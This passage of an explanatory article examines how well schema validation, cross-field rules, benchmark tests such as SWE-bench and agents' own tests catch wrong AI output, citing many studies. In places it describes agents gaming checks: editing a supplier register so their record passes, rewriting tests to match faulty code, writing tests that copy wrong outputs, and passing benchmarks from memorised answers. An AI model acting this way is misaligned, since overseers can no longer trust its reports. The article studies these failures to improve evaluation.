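| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Some of the additional wrong values probably come from outputs that would previously have failed and had no values to count. But enforcement made almost 1,600 more outputs valid without increasing the number of correct records, so a valid record was slightly less likely to be fully correct than before.

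The effects of enforcement on larger models are mixed but mostly smaller. When Singh and colleagues turned on enforcement for three models on the meeting transcripts, the accuracy of values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In Ferguson and colleagues' tests, enforcement lowered GPT-5's score on credit agreements from 86.9% to 70.0%. It also reduced the overall share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, largely because providers rejected schemas that were too big or complicated. All the providers rejected the résumé schema, although models had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when the schema was only part of the prompt.

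With a large recent model and a simple schema, enforcement probably makes the values neither much better nor much worse. With a small model or a large schema, the values are worth comparing with and without enforcement, because the rate of valid records won't show a loss like the one in Ray's calendar.

### Required fields and invented values

The assumption that the schema permits the correct answer fails whenever a required field has no value in the source. Suppose an invoice gives no due date, but the schema above requires one in digits. No valid record can then be correct. The model may correctly assign 90% probability to null and 10% to tokens that begin a date. The mask removes null, so the date tokens' share rises from 10% to 100%, and the record will contain an invented date.

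A closed list of allowed values can also force a wrong value. If the schema allows only three currencies and the invoice is in Swiss francs, which isn't one of them, any currency the model can choose will be wrong.

Without enforcement, the model could have left the date out. The validator would then have rejected the record, and someone might have looked at the invoice. Ferguson and colleagues make the related point that with large schemas, a model writing freely can skip a difficult field, but an enforced grammar makes it fill in every mandatory one.

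The simplest remedy is to permit an explicit "not stated":

```
"due_date": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$",
  "description": "Null if the invoice states no due date."
}
```

The pattern applies only to text, so null passes. In the example above, null would keep its 90%. Leaving the field on the required list helps, because the model then has to write either a date or an explicit null, and a reader can tell "the agent found no date" from "the agent skipped this field". The currency list could include "other", with a separate field for the currency's name.

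Permitting null allows a different error, in which the model writes null even though the invoice states a date, and that record is also valid. Ferguson and colleagues score the two errors separately, calling an invented value a hallucination and a missing one an omission. They note that a hallucination puts false information into a system, while an omission loses true information. For a payment, an omission is usually preferable because software can send every null to a person. If null might mean either "not stated" or "illegible", a second field can record which.

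How much a null option reduces invented values will depend on the model, and many benchmarks don't measure this well. In LLMStructBench, for example, every message contains all the information its schema requires, so a model never has to mark a value as absent. To measure the effect, a test set needs to include documents with missing values.

### What validation does catch

Validation is more useful when nothing has enforced the schema. GPT-OSS-20B produced text that wasn't JSON for 659 of the 5,000 Wikipedia records. In ExtractBench, 31 of the 103 invalid outputs had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids, and nine stopped before the end.

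Truncation can happen even with constrained decoding, because the mask only restricts which token comes next, and the model can reach its length limit before the record is complete. A validator catches a record that breaks off in the middle. It won't catch a list that stops after 60 of 100 invoice lines but is closed with valid syntax, unless the schema or a later rule specifies the number of lines.

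A schema also catches some errors in types and units. If the agent writes "245 EUR" where the schema requires a number, the record fails. If it writes the amount in cents, 24500, a maximum of 10,000 would reject it. Such limits catch only large errors, and they can also reject correct values. A maximum of 120 minutes would have rejected Ray's 180-minute meeting, but it would also reject a real three-hour meeting and accept an hour-long entry for a 30-minute meeting.

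Validation protects the program that reads the record, even when a pass is no evidence that the values are correct. Without a type check, a program that expects numbers may add the text "120" to the text "80", which gives "12080" in some programming languages, and continue with that result. Forbidding extra fields stops an agent from adding something like "approved": true that a payment system might act on. To provide this protection, the validator should run where the record enters the receiving program. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* that an agent framework's report of success may mean only that the call to the model completed.

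### Adding rules about the values

Some fields in the payment record constrain others, so checking them against each other can catch errors that the schema misses. These checks run in ordinary code after schema validation.

**The lines must add up to the total.** This rule rejects the record with the total of 254 and catches a single misread or missing line. It misses a wrong currency and errors that leave the lines and total consistent. For real invoices, the rule has to include tax, discounts and delivery charges and allow for rounding, or it will reject correct records. For example, with 21% tax, lines of 120, 80 and 45 euros lead to a total of 296.45 euros.

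Checking that the lines add up to the total is informative only if the agent read the lines and the total separately. An agent that fills in the total by adding up its own lines will always pass, even if it misread one of them. The instructions should therefore ask for the total as printed, and the code should do the addition.

**The dates must be real and in order.** Code can reject 2026-13-45, and it can reject a due date before the invoice date. Suppose a European invoice is dated 04/05/2026 (4 May) and due 03/06/2026 (3 June). If an agent reads both dates with the month first, it gets 5 April and 6 March, and code rejects them because the due date is before the invoice date. If the agent misreads only the invoice date, it gets 5 April and 3 June, which pass.

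If the invoice states that payment is due in 30 days, a stricter rule can require the due date to be exactly 30 days after the invoice date. This rule rejects a record with an invoice date of 5 April and a due date of 3 June. It accepts a record in which the agent misread the invoice date and calculated the due date from it, because those dates are 30 days apart.

**The supplier must exist in a register.** This rule checks the record against outside information. It catches fewer typing errors when more of the possible supplier numbers are in use. If supplier numbers have five digits and 4,000 of the 100,000 possible numbers are in use, a random wrong number will match a real supplier 4% of the time. If the company assigns numbers in sequence with few gaps, most wrong numbers close to the right one will match a real supplier.

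The lookup can't detect when an agent picks the wrong supplier from the register, perhaps one with a similar name. Comparing the name and bank account on the invoice with those in the register would catch many of these cases. The agent must not be able to edit the register, or it could add the missing supplier and make its own record pass. If the register is out of date, the lookup will reject a genuine new supplier.

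The gain from a rule depends on how many of the actual errors break it. Shapiro and colleagues tested additional rules with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on three tasks that did not include invoices. The average quality score stayed at 0.867 for database queries, rose from 0.966 to 0.973 for questions about company policy, and rose from 0.920 to 0.933 for sorting support requests. Each figure comes from only 45 runs, so the small gains could be noise. It makes sense to collect some wrong records and identify their errors before writing rules.

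Some wrong records will satisfy every rule of this kind. ExtractBench Pro includes a report of share holdings with several later amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. An extractor that misses the note reports one holding as 181,170 instead of 164,865, and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong. The wrong figure is a valid number from a real table in the right document. It may well add up with the figures around it, and the company it belongs to exists. A checker has to read the note to find the error.

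## Tests written by someone other than the agent

Rules that compare one field of a record with another use only what the agent has written. A test written by someone who knows what the program should do adds an outside expectation. If that person wrote the test before the agent started work, and the agent can't see it, the agent's misreading of the task can't have shaped the test, which gives it an advantage over most other checks. Studies have now measured fairly well how much a pass on such a test is worth, mostly on one family of benchmarks.

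### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where developers propose changes as pull requests and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. From about 90,000 pull requests, the researchers selected merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after applying the developers' fix and kept only tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

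The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else, and a typical task has about 50 of them.

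The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

The fail-to-pass tests are an independent check, because the developers wrote them for their own fix and the agent never sees them. The pass-to-pass tests are easier for the agent to see, because they come from the project. *SWE-Fixer* (2025) describes a system that runs them on each candidate patch and generates another patch if a test fails.

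Tests written by someone other than the agent can still be incomplete. A developer who writes a test alongside a fix usually wants to confirm that this fix works. An agent may solve the problem in another way and make a mistake that the developer had no reason to think of. For example, the 45-day test of the late fee misses the early charge even if a colleague wrote it.

### Wrong patches that passed

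SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other files test. Running every test file is an easy fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran every test file in each project on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. One patch to Django, a web framework, encoded session data in a form that Django's existing decoding function couldn't read. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a version for several programming languages, runs each project's full suite when it selects tasks.

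Other wrong patches pass all the developers' tests, and finding them takes new tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write some. They ran each new test on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed. In one task, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The developers' test had values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values. The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks were wrong. They also found 79 wrong patches that had passed because the grading software misread the test logs, in some cases mistaking a line of description for a test name.

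*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

The first stage looks for relevant code that the tests never run. The model reads the issue, the developers' fix and their tests, and writes more tests. It then revises any new tests that depend on details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program traces which lines supply values to the changed code or use values from it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

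The second stage looks for errors in code that the tests do run. The model seeds faults by writing variants of the developers' fix that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each variant behaves differently from the fix. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, the model adds a test to catch it. If a variant that behaves the same as the fix fails, the model loosens the test it failed. In one issue, a file reader needed to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A variant that recognised only "NO" and "no" passed the original tests, which used no other spelling.

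Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

One of the tasks was to change how Django passes a password to the program that connects to a PostgreSQL database. The new method uses an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed. They failed when a strengthened test used a number as the password.

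Much of the gain came from asking a model for more tests. Before tracing and the wrong variants were added, the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tracing raised this to 198, and the wrong variants raised it to 251.

### How far to trust the stronger tests

Since a model wrote these tests, they need checking too. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a test required some detail of the developers' fix. In one, the developers had happened to shorten a displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78%. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15% of the patches.

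They also labelled 100 of the variants by hand and agreed with the models' vote on 98. Two of them sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. This sorting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published categories include none for correct patches that were wrongly rejected.

A harder problem is that the procedure treats the developers' fix as the standard. Wang and colleagues also had a model write tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project stated which behaviour was required. One of the undecided patches fixed an error in saving a chart, but a chart loaded back from the file no longer had the canvas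 it was drawn on. The developers' fix kept the canvas, which the issue had never mentioned.

The developers' code can contradict their own description of it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jansson, a JSON library. The description of a new function called for a return value of 0 when the input is not a JSON object, but the developers' code returns −1. A test that took its expected value from that code would reject a function that followed the description.

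Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. This is probably too low, since it counts none of the undecided patches as errors. The 19.78% figure is probably too high, since some of the rejected patches may differ from the developers' fix only in ways that nobody had specified. The two studies also examined different agents, so the gap may partly reflect a real difference in error rates. It seems fair to call the Django patches wrong, because they fail on a numeric password that the developers' version accepts.

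### What a pass was worth for different agents

The scores that Yu and colleagues publish for each agent make it possible to estimate false acceptance rates. Suppose that the strengthened tests are always right and that the original tests never rejected a correct patch. The leading agent then solved 62.2% of the tasks and got 37.8% wrong. Since 78.8% of its patches passed the original tests, 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points were wrong patches that passed, which is a false acceptance rate of 44%. The same calculation for three other agents, which worked only through a command line, gives:

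| Agent | Passed original tests | Also passed stronger tests | Share of passing patches that were right | Share of wrong patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 79% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 72% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 70% | 3% |

The same tests let through 3% of the weakest model's wrong patches and 44% of the leading agent's. A likely explanation is that a weak model's patches often fail to solve the reported problem, and the developers' tests catch that failure. A strong agent usually handles the reported case but fails on a case that nobody tested.

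A pass raised the chance that a patch was right from 17% to 72% for GPT-4o, but only from 62% to 79% for the leading agent. A false acceptance rate measured on last year's agent may therefore be much too low for its successor, even if the tests haven't changed.

Both assumptions behind the table are only roughly true. The rates in the last column are too high where the strengthened tests rejected good patches, and too low where the original tests rejected good patches, because fewer patches were really wrong in that case.

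### Correct patches that failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, to read Python's type hints. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and a test file imports it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any of the tests in that file can run.

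In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in the same function. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often made the requested fix and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where unfair tests are most likely. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the full 500 have such faults, even if the unaudited tasks have none. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the figure for the benchmark at 5% to 10%.

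A pass on an unfair test can also mean that the model remembered the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text, so their training data evidently included this material. Even when the tests are hidden, a pass that depends on remembering the answer is weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem. An agent working on a company's private code is much less likely to have seen the answer.

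OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The main faults were again overly strict tests and descriptions that left out what the tests required, along with misleading descriptions and tests that covered too little.

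Estimates of how common low coverage is depend heavily on how one looks for it. OpenAI's engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, they found that in 97 of them at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. OpenAI's count and Yu's measure different things, since OpenAI was looking for tasks broken enough to distort a score. Still, people reading a test suite probably notice an unfair requirement more easily than a missing test.

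### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even a complete and fair set of tests would cover only what the program does, but a maintainer who merges a patch also has to work with its code afterwards. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

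They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The automatic score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate.

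Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the "half" is not a false acceptance rate for correctness and can't be compared directly with the 11% and 20% above. It is closer to measuring the last of the four claims a pass might support, that the work does what the user wanted. The maintainers' judgments were a noisy standard for that, since they turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted.

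METR helped the models by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests, but hurt them by giving them no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That is far less than OpenAI's audit might suggest, but METR had not chosen the patches at random and OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult tasks.

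The problem also occurs with larger changes. The human-written changes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, while those for the 18 tasks in an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), averaged more than 500. In that study too, agents from early 2025 often produced code that worked but that nobody could use without further effort because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems.

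### Inspecting an inherited suite

Most people who rely on a test suite to accept an agent's work did not write the suite, but they can quickly check it for a few faults. Tests for a new feature or a repair should fail on the old code, pass on a version known to be correct, and run the lines that changed. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) applied this check to SWE-bench Verified and dropped 44 tasks that failed it, although engineers had already reviewed them all. The whole suite should run, except for tests of code style and tests that fail at random. It is also worth confirming that a failed test leads to a rejection, given the 79 wrong patches that were accepted because of misread logs.

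One way to find untested inputs is to list the kinds of input the program should accept and mark the ones that appear in a test. For the Django password, the list would have had "text" marked and "number" unmarked. For the late fee, it should include both sides of the 30-day limit. A report of which lines the tests ran won't replace this list, because the line that compares the number of days with 30 also runs when the payment is 45 days late.

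Tracing each of a test's expected results back to the agent's instructions reveals unstated requirements. If an expected result isn't in the instructions and the agent couldn't reasonably infer it from the surrounding code, it belongs in the instructions or should come out of the test. Sometimes nobody has decided what the program should do, as with the canvas of the reloaded chart. More testing can't settle that, so the program's owner has to decide.

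Tests tied to one implementation often require exact error messages, internal function names, or an order or length that nobody asked for. A good way to find such tests is to have someone solve the task again without seeing the first solution and run the tests on the result. If the second solution is correct but fails a test, that test is too strict.

Loosening a test can, however, make it accept wrong outputs. In one case, Yu and colleagues replaced a test for an exact error message with one that checks for the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the column names "time" and "flux". The new test accepts other correct wordings, but it would also accept a message with the two column names swapped.

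## Tests the agent writes for its own code

Many tasks come without tests, so the agent often writes its own, runs them and reports that they all pass. These tests can lack the independence that made the hidden tests in SWE-bench useful, because the same mistake may have affected both the code and the tests.

The late-fee function shows how this happens. Here is the faulty version in Python:

```
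def late_fee(amount, days_late):
    if days_late >= 30:
        return round(amount * 0.02, 2)
    return 0
```

The rule is "more than 30 days", so the comparison should be `>` rather than `>=`, and the fee on day 30 should be zero.

### Three ways for a test to repeat the error

In the simplest case, the agent copies the expected value from the code. It runs the function for 245 euros and 30 days, sees 4.90, and writes:

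```
assert late_fee(245, 30) == 4.90
```

An assertion makes the test fail unless its condition holds. This one was bound to hold because the agent copied the expected value from the function's output. If the agent had typed 0.2 instead of 0.02 in the function, it would have copied 49.00 into the test, and the test would still have passed.

The agent can also write the same line without running anything. Suppose it misreads "more than 30 days" as "30 days or more", calculates 2% of 245 as 4.90, and expects that fee on day 30. This test is a little better than the copied one because it would fail if the function returned 49.00, but it can't catch a misreading that is also in the code. The two tests are identical, so someone who reads only the test file can't tell how the agent arrived at 4.90.

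The third route involves a stand-in. Programmers often replace one part of a program during a test, for example so that the test doesn't charge a real card. (They call the replacement a mock.) Suppose another function works out what the customer owes:

```
def amount_due(amount, days_late):
    return amount + late_fee(amount, days_late)
```

The agent writes a test of `amount_due` for day 30 and replaces `late_fee` with a stand-in that always returns 0. The test passes because the result is 245, as the contract requires, but the real `late_fee` never ran. A reviewer who compares the expected value with the contract will find it correct, and so may miss this problem even if they would have caught the other two.

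### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests get when it has already seen faulty code. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all of which are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP consist mostly of short functions, while BigCodeBench has longer tasks that draw on 139 libraries.

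Each model wrote ten solutions to every task. The researchers kept the solutions that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They then dropped those that failed more than half the tests and, where several remained for a task, chose the one that failed the fewest. The remaining faults were therefore hard to find.

The study separates triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. For the late-fee function:

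| Test | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, expects 4.90 | No | No |
| 30 days, expects 4.90 | Yes | No |
| 30 days, expects 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the main comparison, each model wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the code or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. The code was a chosen faulty solution, which the researchers inserted as the model's own reply so that both conditions used the same faults. Tests written from the description detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. Every model detected fewer faults after the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

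The paper reports these differences as percentages, with an average of "11.7% more faults", but they must be percentage points. A relative increase of 11.7% would raise 14% to less than 16%. The rise from 14% to 25% is a relative increase of nearly 80%.

Giving the test writer the task description along with the code did not solve the problem. In fresh conversations, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by a further 1.9 points, a change that was not statistically significant for any model. The models seem to have made little use of the description once they could see the code.

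Asking the model to think more didn't help either. The researchers asked it to summarise the code first, reason step by step about the expected behaviour, or draft tests and then answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them. With each prompt, detection stayed about 13 to 16 points below the level reached with the description alone.

The gap doesn't come from tests running less of the code either. Claude Haiku 4.5's tests ran 97.3% of the lines when it wrote them from the description and 97.4% when it wrote them after the code. The number of tests doesn't explain the gap, since the self-questioning prompt led the same model to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, and they still found fewer faults. Tests written from the description often *triggered* fewer faults than the others but detected more. This suggests that the expected values cause the gap, although Konstantinou and colleagues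 did not grade those values directly.

They also repeated the experiment on MBPP with descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vague. Tests written from these descriptions still had a fault detection rate 11 to 14 points higher than tests written from the full description and the code. A vague description alone was apparently a better source of expected values than a full description shown with faulty code.

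These detection rates allow a rough estimate of how much a pass should raise confidence that a program is correct. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 programs are correct, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong programs pass unless the tests detect a fault. Tests written from the description miss 75% of the 300 wrong programs, or 225, so 76% of the 925 programs that pass are correct. Tests written after the code miss 258 wrong programs, so a pass raises confidence only from 70% to 73%.

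The gain is probably larger for everyday errors, because the study selected faults that are hard to find. But the assumption that correct programs always pass is generous. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, had three older models write tests for a benchmark's reference solutions. Failed assertions made up 64% of the errors they recorded, which suggests that the models often expected the wrong answer from correct code. An agent that sees such a failure has to change either the code or the test. If it always changes the test to match the code, its code will pass whether or not it is correct.

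### Finding the input but missing the answer

In a later study with the same five models, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests trigger a fault but accept the wrong output. They collected 6,066 faults that the models had made on four benchmarks. Their selection was stricter than in the earlier study, as they included only faults that no more than a quarter of the available tests could trigger. They then assembled suites of model-written tests that ran as much of the code as possible, or caught as many artificial errors as possible. On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. For GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, they triggered more than three quarters of the faults and detected about 1%.

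The researchers then took the tests that had triggered a fault, kept their inputs, and had a model write new expected results from the task description without seeing the code. This is a favourable setting, because a real agent doesn't know which inputs will expose its error. Even so, the improved suites detected at most about 30% of the faults. The best result was a rise from 1% to 28.6%, and the average gain was 6.6 percentage points.

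These gains appear only in the suites chosen for catching artificial errors. The suites chosen for running more of the code did exactly as well as before. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because only the assertions changed, but that was true of all the suites, so it doesn't explain why only some improved. The finding that even the best results were low seems more reliable than the size of the improvement.

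*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, a 2026 study, also suggests that hiding the code makes expected results follow the specification more closely. Five models received plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library, but not the code. The expected results they wrote agreed more often with the requirements than with the program. Ten bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with the fixed code. The requirements therefore described exactly the behaviour that the bug affected, which ordinary requirements often don't.

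Some tools divide the work of writing a test. In one that Chu and colleagues describe, one agent designs the inputs and another uses a Python interpreter to calculate the expected outputs. That should prevent many arithmetic mistakes, but it wouldn't correct a misreading of "more than 30 days", since the interpreter would still calculate 2% of 245 for day 30. Other tools run several generated programs on the same input and look for disagreements. Chu and colleagues note that someone then has to resolve them, and that the result depends on how reliable the comparison program is.

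### More tests from the same source

An agent can easily write 50 tests, but 50 passes can be misleading if the tests all look for the same kinds of error. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that model-written tests fall into a "homogenization trap", in which they concentrate on the kinds of error models tend to make and neglect others.

Researchers collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions for each. Models wrote 50 tests per problem, many of which were invalid. The valid tests often caught less than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught all of them for fewer than 10% of the problems.

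The models' tests were lenient towards the models' own code as well. Solutions written by the models easily passed these tests and did substantially better on them than on the official tests from AtCoder, a contest site. The human submissions alone would have been weak evidence of this, because a model might be better at testing its own code if its tests target the errors it is likely to make.

Ma and colleagues also derive an approximate limit on what more tests can achieve. Let *p* be the average chance that one test catches a given error, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between the tests' detections. Then *n* tests are worth only about

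n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so the chance of catching the error levels off at about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching the error and the correlation between tests is 0.1. Fifty tests are then equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and catch the error 59% of the time, compared with 99.5% for fifty independent tests. Adding more tests can't raise the chance above about 65%.

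The experiments that support this formula took the expected outputs from a correct solution, so the levelling off came entirely from test inputs that were too similar. If the agent has also misread the task, some errors will pass its tests, however many it writes.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such misreadings on purpose by inserting one misleading sentence into each task description while leaving the required behaviour unchanged. Suppose the late-fee task said that customers always pay either within 20 days or after 40. A programmer who believed this might be careless about the boundary at day 30, and a tester who believed it would have no reason to test it.

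The experiments used four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, all now old. Each model wrote 64 programs per task, and a selector chose one. In the main results, the selector did this by running model-written tests. With the largest open model, the share of tests that included an input contradicting the false sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points when the sentence was present. In 12.0% of HumanEval+ tasks, up from 4.7%, the test-based selector chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available.

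Adding more tests or more programs from the same prompt recovered little of the loss. Removing the false sentence from the test writer's prompt, while keeping the same programs, reduced wrong choices for all three models the researchers tried it on. In practice nobody knows which sentence is false, so this fix isn't directly available. But the comparison shows that the false sentence caused some of the wrong choices through the tests, separately from its effect on the programs.

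### What agents use their tests for

Agents working on real software often use test files to see what the code does rather than to check whether it is correct. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models worked on the same 500 tasks with a standard prompt that advised testing edge cases and left the rest to the model.

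Models that wrote tests more often did not reliably solve more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 did so for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Agents ran their new tests an average of about 6.5 times on tasks they failed, compared with 4.8 on tasks they solved, so frequent testing may simply mean that the agent was struggling.

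The test files of five of the models (GPT-5.2 wrote too few to include) contained about 44,000 statements that print a value and fewer than 9,000 assertions. Printing `late_fee(245, 30)` shows the agent 4.90, but the agent may not notice that this is wrong. A print statement can't fail unless the program crashes, so a file with only print statements will "pass" with almost any output. Between 15% and 20% of the assertions checked only something basic, such as whether a result exists or has the right type.

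In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt, asking two models to write new tests and two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped writing tests | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
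| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as before, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed. The main difference was in how much text the models read per task. Without new test files, Kimi read about half as much and DeepSeek about a third less.

The results suggest that a new test file is poor evidence that a patch is correct, but they don't establish that the tests were useless. Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out the code with a quick command.

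### Crashes, later changes and choosing between patches

A self-written test can reveal a crash even if the agent has misread the contract, because detecting a crash doesn't require a correct expected value. It can also catch slips in the code, provided the agent worked out the expected value separately. Running the code can also correct the agent's mistaken assumptions about how it behaves, such as the order in which a library function returns dates.

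A test whose expected value was copied from the code's own output can still reveal later breakage, but not errors that were already there. If the copied output was wrong, the test will fail when someone corrects the code.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures this problem. The researchers put small faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, using only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Ordinary test generators would have discarded the tests that revealed it, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

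After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. A programmer who corrects such a fault will see a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. For example, if the agent's test checks for 4.90 euros on day 30, correcting `>=` to `>` looks like a mistake.

Errors in the tests matter less when the agent uses them to choose between several patches, because the tests only have to rank the patches. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that expands a problem report into a detailed requirement, writes a patch from it, and scores the patch on ten generated test scripts. If the patch fails any script, the system revises the requirement and tries again. It runs up to four rounds and keeps the patch with the best score.

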